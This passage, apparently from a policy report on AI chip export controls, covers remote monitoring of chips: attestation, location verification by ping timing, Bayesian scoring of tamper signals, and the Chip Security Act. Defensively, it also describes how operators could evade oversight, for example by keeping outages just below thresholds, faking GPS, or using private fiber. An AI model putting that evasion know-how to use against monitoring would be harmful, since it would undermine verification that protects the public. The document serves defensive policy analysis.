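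Petrie's proposed off-switch keeps only a public key on the chip, so there is no secret key to extract. If a design does need secrets, Petrie recommends using many different ones so that reading one block does not unlock the rest. The off-switch could help enforce a limit after monitoring has failed, but it could not replace attestation, because a chip with only a public key can check a license but cannot sign a report.

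### When a thief has the chipmaker's key

A forger who has a chip's key can misrepresent that chip, while one who has a chipmaker's key can affect every product that relies on that key. The kind of damage also depends on which key the forger has.

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU's attestation key | Forge reports for that GPU under its current firmware | Update the firmware and refuse the old key |
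| One GPU's identity key | Forge all of that GPU's reports, probably including those after an update | Revoke the key and examine the GPU |
| One host processor's key | Forge reports about one server, or many if the verifier accepts any genuine processor | Revoke the key and tie each server to a known processor |
| Chipmaker's certificate key | Create convincing identities for chips that do not exist | Accept only public keys recorded at enrollment |
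| Chipmaker's firmware-signing key | Get altered firmware past secure boot on real chips | Compare measurements with independently stored reference values |
| Chipmaker's reference-value key | Make altered firmware appear on the approved list | Keep a public record of reference values and revoke the key |

An overseer that keeps its own register of chips' public keys would be better protected than one that trusts any certificate from Nvidia. If a thief used Nvidia's certificate key to certify 5,000 chips that don't exist, none of their public keys would be in the register. The thief might still register fake chips as new purchases, so the overseer would also need shipping records and a trusted person to enroll the hardware.

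Altered firmware with a valid Nvidia signature would pass secure boot, but its measurement should still not match any approved reference value. A thief who also had the key used to sign reference values could add the altered firmware's measurement to the approved list. Storing the two keys separately would make this harder, as would requiring an outside auditor to approve new values.

Even if no one steals the firmware signing keys, the chipmaker could misuse them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a chip's designer might abuse its usual authority to sign firmware updates, perhaps to help its own government. The paper also argues that secure revocation is necessary and would keep a stolen key from creating a permanent vulnerability.

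A stolen signing key is hard to revoke if the chip checks firmware with a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. The chipmaker could stop using the private key, but existing chips would still accept firmware signed by the thief. The chipmaker could prepare for this beforehand by building several public keys into each chip, with a fuse to disable each one. If a chip was sold without backup keys, measurements would have to reveal the altered firmware, or the owner would have to replace the chip.

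## Network connections that remote monitoring requires

Nonces, license renewals and timed tasks have to travel between the chips and the overseer, but they need very little bandwidth. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and each sends a 10-kilobyte report every hour. The site then sends 1 gigabyte an hour, or about 2.2 megabits a second, less than a typical high-definition video stream. Even if every chip reported within the same minute, the site would need only about 133 megabits a second.

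Bandwidth is a problem only if the overseer wants the raw evidence behind a verdict. Spina and colleagues note that checking the core of an operating system can require examining gigabytes of memory. If each of the site's 12,500 servers sent 2 gigabytes an hour, the site would need about 56 gigabits a second, 25,000 times as much.

It is harder to keep the connection working, keep attackers out of it and get permission for it. Data center firewalls normally block requests from outside, and some operators will have promised their customers that nothing on the servers contacts a third party.

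### Choosing a network layout

The simplest layout uses a gateway, a computer at the edge of the site that collects the chips' reports and forwards them to the overseer's verifier, so the chips never connect to the internet directly. An operator who runs the gateway can't alter a signed report without being detected, but can choose which reports to drop.

The operator and the overseer also have to agree on whether the chips or the gateway will encrypt the reports. If each chip encrypts its reports so that only the overseer can read them, the operator can't tell what data is leaving its building. The operator can read the reports if the chips only sign them and the gateway encrypts them before sending them over the internet. The overseer loses little by allowing this, since the operator already knows what firmware it runs, and the operator would probably accept the connection more readily.

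A verifier inside the site can check the raw evidence and send out only signed verdicts. For chip oversight, it should be a sealed device that belongs to the overseer and has its own battery. It could then keep sending nonces and recording the answers while the outside connection was down. The operator could still unplug it or try to break into it, so the overseer would have one more device to protect.

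Many operators would insist on an outbound-only connection, in which the firewall accepts only connections started inside the site. The overseer can still send nonces over a connection the gateway has opened, but it can't start a surprise check unless the gateway keeps a connection open or regularly polls for new requests. If the gateway polls every ten minutes, a surprise check could be delayed by up to ten minutes.

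Reports can also travel over a separate management network. Many servers have a small management controller that has its own network port and keeps working when the main operating system crashes. Sending reports through this controller would make a crash less likely to cause a missed check-in, and would keep the reports off the network that carries customers' data. But these controllers can often restart a server or replace its firmware, so an intruder on the management network could do a lot of damage.

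| Layout | What the operator can see | What the operator can block |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The reports, or only their source, size and timing if the chips encrypt them | Any chip's reports |
| Verifier inside the site | Messages entering and leaving the sealed device | Any chip's answers, or all verdicts |
| Outbound-only connection | The same as with a gateway | Any report, and the moment when a request gets in |
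| Separate management network | Which server is reporting, and when | Any server's reports, without disturbing its other work |
| Backup route supplied by the overseer | Little beyond the equipment and its activity | The whole route, by cutting its cable, antenna or power |

With any of these layouts, one broken cable can stop all reports from the site, so the site needs a backup route. If two connections were each down 0.1 percent of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and their failures were independent, both would be down together for only about 32 seconds a year. But real connections often share a trench, a power supply or a gateway, so the overseer should ask where the cables run. Because the reports need little bandwidth, a modest satellite link could carry them all from 100,000 chips. A backup also makes a long silence harder for the operator to explain, though an overseer would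 still have to investigate the cause.

Spina and colleagues suggest MQTT for connections that often drop out. MQTT is a lightweight messaging system that can resend a message until the receiver confirms it. It depends on an intermediate server outside the protected environment, which adds another possible point of failure.

### Isolated and classified sites

Some sites have no outside connection. Military and intelligence agencies isolate, or "air-gap," their most sensitive networks, and some companies may do the same to protect model weights.

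A one-way link is the smallest exception to that rule. Engineers build one, called a data diode, by putting a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a detector at the other, so no software error can make data flow backward. A diode that points outward lets reports leave and keeps remote intruders out, but it doesn't prevent leaks. Classified networks usually worry most about leaks, so their diodes tend to point inward. An inward link could deliver nonces and licenses but couldn't send reports back.

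A one-way link out of the site makes it harder to prove that reports are fresh, because the overseer can't send a nonce for the chips to sign. Sending a month's nonces in advance wouldn't help, since the operator could have the chips sign all of them on the first day. A sealed device inside the site could instead generate each nonce when a report is due and sign the chips' answer together with the time. The overseer also can't confirm receipt, so the site has to send each report several times in case a copy gets lost.

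If even a one-way link is unacceptable, a courier can carry the reports out in batches. A site with 10,000 chips that report hourly would produce about 17 gigabytes a week, which fits on one write-once disc. A security officer could examine the disc before it left. Removing a sensitive field from a signed report would normally invalidate the signature, so each chip should sign a list of hashes, one for each field. The officer could then remove a field and leave its hash. The chip would need to mix a random number into each field before hashing it, or someone could guess a short value and check it against the hash.

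Couriers delay detection:

longest delay = time between batches + delivery time + checking time

The table assumes one day for delivery and one day for checking a batch of reports.

| Connection | What can cross it | Longest wait before the overseer learns that a chip has gone silent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way connection, hourly reports | Reports, requests, licenses and location checks | Just over an hour |
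| One-way link out, hourly reports | Reports only | Just over an hour |
| Weekly batches carried by courier | Reports out, requests back | About nine days |
| 30-day licenses carried by hand, with no other reports | Renewal requests and licenses | About a month |

The delay also weakens the evidence, because a week between batches would give an operator time to extract a chip's key and sign the reports the chip had missed. The sealed device inside the site would prevent this by recording which answers arrived on time.

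Licenses delivered by courier have to last until the next visit, with some days to spare. Courier delivery suits chips that can store several licenses. Petrie's embedded design requires a new license after every restart, so a brief power cut could leave a chip idle until a courier made a round trip.

Location checks need a fast answer, so couriers and one-way links cannot support them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to periodic on-site audits as the alternative for air-gapped sites under the proposed Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" would allow predictable visits, which an operator could prepare for.

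Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe another method that needs no network connection. The overseer picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending the owner a replacement while the chip is away. But a classified site might refuse to let any hardware leave.

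Chips could also check on one another without contacting anyone outside. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida described such a system in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Neighboring systems regularly ping each other, so anyone trying to move one unnoticed would have to move the whole group. Because the pings show only that the machines are together, this method does not establish their location, and the result still has to reach the overseer.

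### How a location check works

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a server in a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond. In a one-millisecond round trip, a signal can cover 200 kilometers in total, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away:

greatest distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

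IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed applying this method to AI chips. A later implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how it could work in practice:

1. The overseer sets up servers called landmarks in confirmed locations. They ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance in each region.
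2. The chip's owner changes its firewall settings so that the chip and the landmarks can communicate.
3. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark and proves its identity with its key. Most GPUs can't manage a network connection, so the server's main processor relays the signed messages.
4. That landmark gives the chip's network address to other landmarks near its claimed location. Each one typically pings the chip 20 times and keeps the shortest result, because congestion only adds time.
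5. Each landmark converts its shortest time into a greatest possible distance, which forms a circle on the map. The chip should be where the circles overlap.
6. The overseer repeats the measurements over hours or days and investigates only if the suspicious results persist.

In step 4, the landmarks contact the chip. A firewall that allows only outbound connections would block this, so the chip would have to open a connection to each landmark instead.

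Suppose a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark in Singapore in six milliseconds. It must be within about 600 kilometers of Singapore, and southern China is about 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip can't be in China. If the answer takes 25 milliseconds, the limit grows to 2,500 kilometers and no longer rules China out. The slow answer doesn't show that the chip is in China, since a congested network or an indirect route could also cause the delay.

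An operator can therefore make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but can't make it look nearer than the physical limit allows. Relaying the request to a distant chip doesn't help, because the extra distance adds time. This works only if the signing key is safe, because otherwise the decoy that Tee and Happel describe could answer from near the landmark.

The chip also takes time to sign its answer. If signing takes five milliseconds, the limit grows by 500 kilometers. The overseer could subtract those five milliseconds, but an operator who found a way to sign faster could then make the chip seem closer than it is. It would be safer to subtract only the shortest possible signing time.

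### Private fiber and other ways to look closer

Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast connections, such as private dark fiber (cable that the public internet doesn't use), can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Whether this contradicts the rule that a chip can't look nearer than it is depends on how the landmark converts time into distance.

The physical limit assumes a straight cable with no delays. Internet traffic takes detours and waits at switches, so the limit is often much too loose. The implementation outline therefore proposes a tighter limit based on past measurements, using a curve that covers about 95 percent of them. Suppose the curve places a chip that answers in ten milliseconds at most 600 kilometers away, while the physical limit allows 1,000. An operator with a direct private cable could put the chip 900 kilometers away and get an answer in nine milliseconds,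 and the curve would wrongly place it within about 540 kilometers.

An overseer should use the physical limit to decide whether a chip could be in a prohibited country, and use the tighter estimate only to choose which chips to investigate. Even the physical limit needs a margin, because radio signals travel through air about 50 percent faster than light does in fiber. If an operator could build a chain of microwave towers, a one-millisecond answer would put the chip within 150 kilometers instead of 100.

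Avellar and Grunewald note that someone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements, so an overseer needs several landmarks, preferably with different hosts. If the chip does the measuring, the landmarks also have to prove their identity. Scott Best of the chip technology company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a private data center could imitate Google's servers and make a chip measure itself as five milliseconds away from them.

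IAPS gives a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method and the network. That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough for a data center near a border, where landmarks would have to be much closer together. O'Gara and colleagues add that combining distances from several landmarks is difficult. One solution uses past data to estimate how likely each location is, then picks the most likely one. The forum post *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* attributes some false alarms to methods that treat constantly changing network congestion as fixed.

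GPS is far more precise, typically to within 3 to 100 meters, but IAPS reports that equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the signals often can't get through a data center's walls.

A satellite internet connection can carry reports but may be useless for location checks. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes almost half a second to make the round trip. Under the formula, the chip could then be almost 50,000 kilometers away, more than twice the distance to the far side of the world. Satellites in low orbits cause much less delay.

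The overseer can also compare a chip's response delay with its earlier delays. If a chip has answered in 6 milliseconds for months and suddenly takes 14, someone may have moved it. IAPS cautions that changes at the data center or elsewhere on the internet can also lengthen the delay, though a new internet route should affect every chip at the site.

### CSET's case for a central system

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compare location checks with other ways of finding smuggled chips. They judge each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

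They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Avellar and Grunewald disagree with this assessment of mail-in inspections. They rate their proposed random return requests as highly effective, but warn that an owner might send a replica or put the right serial number on the wrong chip. Embassy staff would catch most such substitutions if they powered up each chip and checked its signature.

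CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This strongly supports using pings as the routine method, but the simulations depend on assumptions about how often smugglers would evade each method, and there is little real-world data on that. CSET still recommends inspections for following up leads.

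CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial." Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The yearly figure is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The original IAPS summary estimated less than $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance. That would pay for at most 13 such servers over three years, so the estimate was presumably based on a much smaller or cheaper network. A demonstration with H100 chips used servers rented from Google, which suggests that an overseer could rent servers instead of building its own.

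These sums are small compared with the value of the chips, and could easily be less than the cost of staff to investigate the alarms. If 1 percent of a million chips gave a suspicious result each year, the overseer would have 10,000 cases to investigate, although many would probably come from the same few sites.

The study mainly recommends centralizing the system. One organization would know where each chip should be and check its location, even after several sales. It could be the US export control agency, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each owner had to report its own chips instead, it could become unclear who was responsible every time a chip changed hands. CSET also wants a third party certified by the agency to run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers such as Nvidia run them. CSET's arrangement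 is better for oversight, because a chipmaker could lose a customer by reporting it, but it would take longer to set up. CSET suggests that regulators let companies test different methods before deciding whether to require one.

CSET warns that location verification has significant, neglected shortcomings. Avellar and Grunewald note that pings can't reveal a diversion in transit, before the chip is installed. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve a US company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. It argues that useful tracking would need vast infrastructure and international cooperation that do not exist. That seems too pessimistic about pings, which need a few hundred servers, but it is a fair criticism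 of any plan to infer a chip's user from its location.

Ping-based tracking is also arriving sooner than some researchers expected. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that it would take two to four years. By September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald had reported that Nvidia was developing it and planned to introduce it on Blackwell chips.

### Security risks of a required connection

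Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that location verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface." Burga contrasts it with geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. Whoever controls a remote shutdown could misuse it, and an outsider might gain access.

Burga's claim holds better for a cloud data center that already has thousands of outside connections than for an isolated one, where a required connection would give intruders a new way in. Even at a connected site, the gateway has to process messages from outside, and a flaw in that software could give an intruder access. The gateway should therefore accept only a few simple types of message, such as nonces and licenses. Firmware updates should arrive by a different route, because a connection that can replace firmware is much more dangerous than one that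 can only carry queries.

An intruder already inside could also use the connection to smuggle data out. At 1 gigabyte an hour, someone who took over the whole reporting channel could send out a 100-gigabyte model in about four days. A gateway that checks the format of every report would make this much slower. If it could predict or verify all but 100 bytes of each report, the 100,000 chips could leak at most 10 megabytes an hour, and stealing the model would take almost 14 months. Less frequent reports, or fewer unpredictable bytes, would slow a thief further.

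The overseer's servers would be an attractive target for thieves and foreign militaries, because a central register would show where the world's most valuable chips are, how many each site has and which ones run outdated firmware. The overseer could store the locations separately from the firmware records and keep exact physical addresses off the landmark servers, which need only a network address and an approximate location.

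An attacker can also block the connection. Flooding the overseer's servers with traffic could make thousands of honest sites miss their check-ins at once. If the sites' licenses expired during the attack, their chips would stop working, so outsiders could shut down data centers without breaking into them. Using several servers with different network providers would make such an attack harder.

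## Combining signals and deciding what to ask for next

An overseer of a million chips would see thousands of missed check-ins and odd readings every month, nearly all with innocent causes. It could not send an inspector each time, so it would need to estimate how likely tampering is in each case and decide what to ask the operator for next.

Under the fixed rules of Spina and colleagues, one failed check makes the whole machine untrusted, while an alert leaves it trusted. These rules work well for clear evidence, such as an unknown firmware hash, but less well for weak evidence, because five separate alerts produce the same result as one.

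### Estimating the chance of tampering

Bayes' rule gives a way to add up weak signals:

new odds = old odds × (how often tampered chips show the signal ÷ how often sound chips show it)

With no published rates for AI accelerators, every number in this example is an assumption. Someone tampers with 1 chip in 10,000 each month. A silence long enough for a physical attack occurs for 90 percent of tampered chips and 2 percent of sound ones. A second anomaly, such as a lasting change in how the chip heats up, occurs for 50 percent of tampered chips and 1 percent of sound ones, and is independent of the silence. In a fleet of a million chips, the monthly figures would be:

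| Group | Tampered chips | Sound chips | Chance that a chip in the group is tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Long silence | 90 | 19,998 | 0.45% |
| Long silence and the second anomaly | 45 | 200 | 18% |

Silence makes tampering about 45 times more likely, yet more than 99 percent of the silent chips are sound. People often overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned about it in 2000 in research on computer intrusion detection, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. In this example, for silence alone to imply at least a 50 percent chance of tampering, no more than about 1 in 11,000 sound chips could go silent each month.

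Waiting for the second anomaly cuts the number of cases from about 20,000 to 245, but it misses half of the tampered chips that went silent. The overseer should therefore examine some of the other silent chips at random. If it examined 200 a month, it would have about a 37 percent chance of picking at least one tampered chip.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If a credible tip raised the estimate for one site to 1 chip in 100, silence alone would give 31 percent, and both signals together would give 96 percent. The overseer should set this estimate before looking at the signals, or it may pick a number that confirms its suspicions.

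The rates of innocent anomalies in untampered chips have to be measured at real sites over a long period. Kimpson calibrated a monitor on about four minutes of one type of permitted work. The monitor then wrongly flagged 11 percent of the rest of that recording, but 29 percent of the same type of work on other days. An overseer who measured innocent anomalies for only one quiet week could similarly underestimate how often they occur.

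### Signals that share a cause

The overseer can multiply the ratios only if the signals are independent. A power cut makes a chip go silent, restart and report a higher boot count. Once the overseer knows that the chip lost power, the higher boot count adds no further evidence of tampering, and the chance of tampering stays at 0.45 percent.

Signals can also partly overlap. A repair can silence a chip and, if technicians remove its cooler, change how it heats up afterward. If 25 percent of silent chips that hadn't been tampered with showed that change, instead of 1 percent, the change would be only twice as common among tampered chips. The chance of tampering given both signals would then be 0.9 percent instead of 18 percent.

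Shared causes matter most when many chips in one place go silent together. If 400 chips in a row of servers stop reporting, the overseer should treat the outage as one event. Multiplying together each chip's 2 percent chance of going silent innocently would make an innocent outage seem impossible. Suppose there are 1,000 such rows, of which about 40 contain a newly tampered chip each month at the assumed rate. Suppose also that the operator switches off 4 of those 40 rows to hide the work, while 10 other rows lose power or cooling innocently. Then 4 of the 14 outages, or 29 percent, are staged.

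That is high enough to justify questions about the row, but if each staged outage hides one tampered chip among 400, the chance that any particular chip was tampered with is only about 0.07 percent. The overseer should therefore look for differences within the row. If only one chip heats up differently after the outage, the shared power cut can't be the reason, and the chance that this chip was tampered with rises to about 3.5 percent.

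Reassuring signals can share a cause too. If the operator controls the software that reports power, temperature and usage, ten normal readings may be no stronger evidence than one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes overlapping checks with devices outside the chips, including sensors that measure the chips' power draw and logs of the traffic between chips.

A power sensor alone may not be enough. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, calculates the most hidden work that could be consistent with a meter reading when the verifier also knows the declared number format. That limit was at least 0.41 machines' worth, and possibly as much as 1.16. With more information about the declared work and stricter assumptions about the hidden work, it fell to 0.059. The paper presents the lower figure as a case study because it would not apply to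 every kind of hidden computing.

### What to ask for, from least to most intrusive

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using location checks routinely and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. Inspections take a lot of staff time, and they note that the US export control agency has a small budget and outdated technology. An overseer could put several cheaper requests before a visit:

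| Request | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate fresh report | A chip that is still offline, or a firmware change that its measurements would show | Altered circuits, a copied key, or a change that someone has reversed |
| Maintenance records | An explanation that conflicts with other evidence, such as a rack-wide power cut that spared the neighboring chips | A false explanation that fits the records |
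| Location check | A chip that is now in a distant country | A trip elsewhere and back |
| Comparison with outside meters | A claimed site-wide power cut during which electricity use never fell, or a large unreported workload | Work on one chip, or anything else that uses little power |
| Timed computing task | A laptop answering for a missing accelerator | A spare accelerator answering, or prohibited work before and after the task |
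| Removal of trust | Nothing, but it limits the harm while the overseer investigates | Every remaining explanation |
| Physical examination | A replaced chip, an opened package or added hardware, if inspectors can recognize it | A copied key, if the theft left no marks |

If the overseer suspects that someone has copied the chip's key, it should rely less on the fresh report and the location check, and move quickly to the meters and the physical examination.

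The overseer can use the same arithmetic to decide how useful a request would be. For the chip with an 18 percent chance of tampering, passing a fresh attestation would lower the chance only to 15 percent, while failing would raise it to 82 percent, assuming that 80 percent of tampered chips and 99 percent of sound ones would pass. If a physical examination finds 90 percent of tampering and never wrongly flags a sound chip, a clean result would lower the chance to about 2 percent. The overseer should still request the attestation first, because it takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

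Maintenance records are more useful if the operator has to submit them before it knows what the overseer will ask. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes a similar arrangement for nuclear fuel factories. A factory might send daily operating data to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the data with what they find. A data center could submit each day's repairs and planned outages in the same way. The operator would then find it harder to make up a pump failure after the overseer asked why a chip had missed a check-in.

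The IAEA also inspects two or more facilities at once when it suspects they might lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice. Operators could do the same with chips. If two sites each claim 1,000 chips but have only 1,500 between them, checking them a week apart might find nothing wrong, while checking them on the same day would reveal the shortage.

Removing trust can mean no longer accepting a chip's reports as evidence or refusing to renew its license. The overseer doesn't have to follow the order in the table. A report signed with a revoked key justifies removing trust immediately, and a tip that someone is about to ship chips abroad may justify an immediate visit.

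An alarm should start an inquiry but isn't enough to settle it. Kimpson compares an alarm from the current monitor to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors follow up because the operator may have a legitimate explanation. The monitor can show only that the work differs from what the operator declared, so undeclared but ordinary scientific computing sets it off just as hidden training does.

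Operators may also refuse a request. If a state refuses access that the IAEA has a right to, the agency treats the refusal as a possible anomaly. If the agency decides that the available information, including the state's explanations, is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection after consulting the state. An overseer of AI chips would need a similar right of access in a law, license or treaty. Otherwise, an operator could refuse every request that might expose tampering.

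### Operators who know the thresholds

An operator who knows that the overseer investigates silences of more than two hours can keep each outage to 115 minutes. The operator can stay just under any fixed limit on power, temperature or errors in the same way. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes that such an attacker can always avoid detection, and examines how much damage they can do while staying below the limit.

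Researchers compared tests that look at one reading at a time with tests that add up small deviations. In one experiment at a small water treatment plant, they made a pump keep adding acid while it reported that it was off. Only the cumulative test detected this, although they had set both tests to the same false alarm rate.

A common cumulative test keeps a running total:

new total = old total + today's difference − allowance, but never less than zero

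Suppose an overseer compares a chip's reported power with a figure based on an independent meter, and the two normally differ by 3 watts. If the overseer investigates only differences of 30 watts or more, an operator can underreport by 29 watts every day without triggering an investigation. If the overseer instead subtracts an allowance of 5 watts from each day's difference and keeps a running total of the remainder, the same operator would add 24 watts a day and pass an alarm threshold of 90 watts on the fourth day.

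The operator can still adapt. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes attackers who stop and start to keep the total below the alarm level. In this example, the operator could underreport for three days, then report honestly for 36 days while the total fell back to zero. It could also exceed the normal difference slightly and underreport by 5 watts every day. The cumulative test doesn't stop the cheating, but it greatly reduces what the operator gains.

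The totals also have to cover more than one chip or company. Ansari describes how a developer could divide a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. By one calculation, training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Unless the providers shared information, none of them would see anything unusual. Similarly, if sites' records weren't combined, an operator could move its outages from site to site without any one site's record looking unusual.

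Random timing helps against tampering that someone can undo before the next check. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, point out that malicious software can enter a device after one measurement and leave before the next. They suggest that irregular intervals could make this harder. Suppose an operator needs altered code for 20 minutes in every hour. If the overseer always checks on the hour, the operator can restore the original code before each check and never be caught. If the overseer takes a new measurement at a random moment in each hour, it has a one in three chance of catching the altered code each time and about a 96 percent chance over eight hours. Two consecutive checks could then be almost two hours apart, which the overseer has to allow for when it sets the interval to detect physical attacks.

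In *ERASMUS*, the device also takes and stores measurements on its own, and the verifier collects them later. Malicious software could delete a stored measurement but couldn't forge a replacement, so the verifier would see the gap. If the operator has physical access to the device, an overseer should still choose the measurement times itself and send a new nonce for each check.

Keeping thresholds secret makes it harder for an operator to stay just below them, but an honest operator then can't tell what will trigger an investigation. A dishonest one can still probe for the thresholds by making small changes and seeing which lead to questions. Sending requests about randomly chosen chips as well makes this harder, because the operator can't be sure what prompted each request. A reasonable compromise is to publish the reporting interval and the types of evidence, and to show the exact thresholds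 only to an independent reviewer.

### Records for an independent review

Secret thresholds make review more important, because the overseer could adjust them later to justify a case against an operator it already suspected. To prevent this, the overseer could publish a hash of the thresholds and assumed rates before they take effect. A reviewer could later check that the overseer used those numbers.

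For each case, the reviewer would need the original signed reports and the nonces the overseer sent. The overseer should also keep the reference values and the list of revoked keys from the date of each report, because a report that passes today might have failed then. Meter readings need their calibration records and margins of error. The file should include every request, when the answer arrived, what the operator said, and who decided on the next step. It should also include checks that found nothing, or the reviewer would see only the evidence against the operator.

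The overseer also has to show that its detectors work. In one test, Kimpson left one type of permitted work out of a monitor's training data but included it when setting the alarm threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms, but it missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It flagged only 0.17 percent of training that nobody had tried to hide, while the working version flagged all of it. An overseer could run similar tests by having a trusted party alter some chips and counting how many the system finds. As Kimpson warns, the test cases must be as hard to detect as real cheating.

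At the IAEA, a group evaluates all relevant information about a country and writes a report, which internal committees review independently. The agency also tells the country the results of each inspection, usually within 60 days, including any discrepancies and whether it has resolved them. A chip operator should get a similar statement and a chance to correct it. Because the case files would contain commercial secrets, the reviewer might have to examine them at the overseer's office.

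With these records, a reviewer could repeat the calculation using different assumptions. If 4 percent of untampered chips went silent each month instead of 2 percent, the 18 percent chance of tampering would fall to about 10 percent. The operator might have maintenance data showing that the higher rate was correct.

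## Objections from the chip industry and the replies

The US debate over remote monitoring has centered on the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to help find advanced chips that smugglers divert to China and other restricted countries. Chipmakers and their trade associations have opposed it since 2025. Some of their objections apply to any report a chip sends, while others apply only if the law makes reports compulsory, the government receives them, or someone can use the same connection to switch chips off.

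### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The original text, Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. A later version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dates from June 28, 2026, and is much more flexible. Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data center AI chips sent abroad, and could choose from four kinds:

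- inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a US company, or another company Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based location checks
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a restricted country

An exporter could therefore comply without its chips ever sending a report.

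Commerce could also require companies to notify its export control agency when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This provision is the most relevant to remote tamper detection, and it has become weaker. The March 2026 version that Rehman quotes required Commerce to include the reporting requirement in its final rule, but under the June version Commerce "may" include it.

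Within two years, and then annually for three more, Commerce would study whether to require stronger mechanisms. It would have to examine ways to prevent tampering, their effect on performance and whether they might create new vulnerabilities, and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. That estimate could help an overseer set check-in intervals.

The bill would not apply to chips in the United States. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require geofencing, a kill switch (which disables a chip remotely), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

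The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. By July, lawmakers were trying to attach it and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and needed only Scott's approval, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. But as of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, which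 could differ from the June version.

### Security holes and the Clipper chip

In August 2025, Nvidia published a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, opposing backdoors and kill switches in chips. Reber called them "permanent flaws" and "a gift to hackers," Tom's Hardware reported. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives the week before over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips, so Nvidia had to reassure customers in China as well as persuade lawmakers in Washington.

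A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's security. If every exported chip had a backdoor or a kill switch, a thief who stole one key might be able to control them all. That is a strong argument against backdoors and kill switches, but a location check is neither. The chip signs an answer to a server's request, and the server cannot read the chip's data or stop its work.

The software that handles the requests is a more realistic concern. If a law led every foreign data center to run the same monitoring program, one flaw in it could expose all of them. Limiting the program to reading from the chip would reduce the damage, and using inspections instead would avoid the problem. The June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but it does not define "meaningfully".

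Reber compared built-in controls to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had a secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government dropped the plan within a few years.

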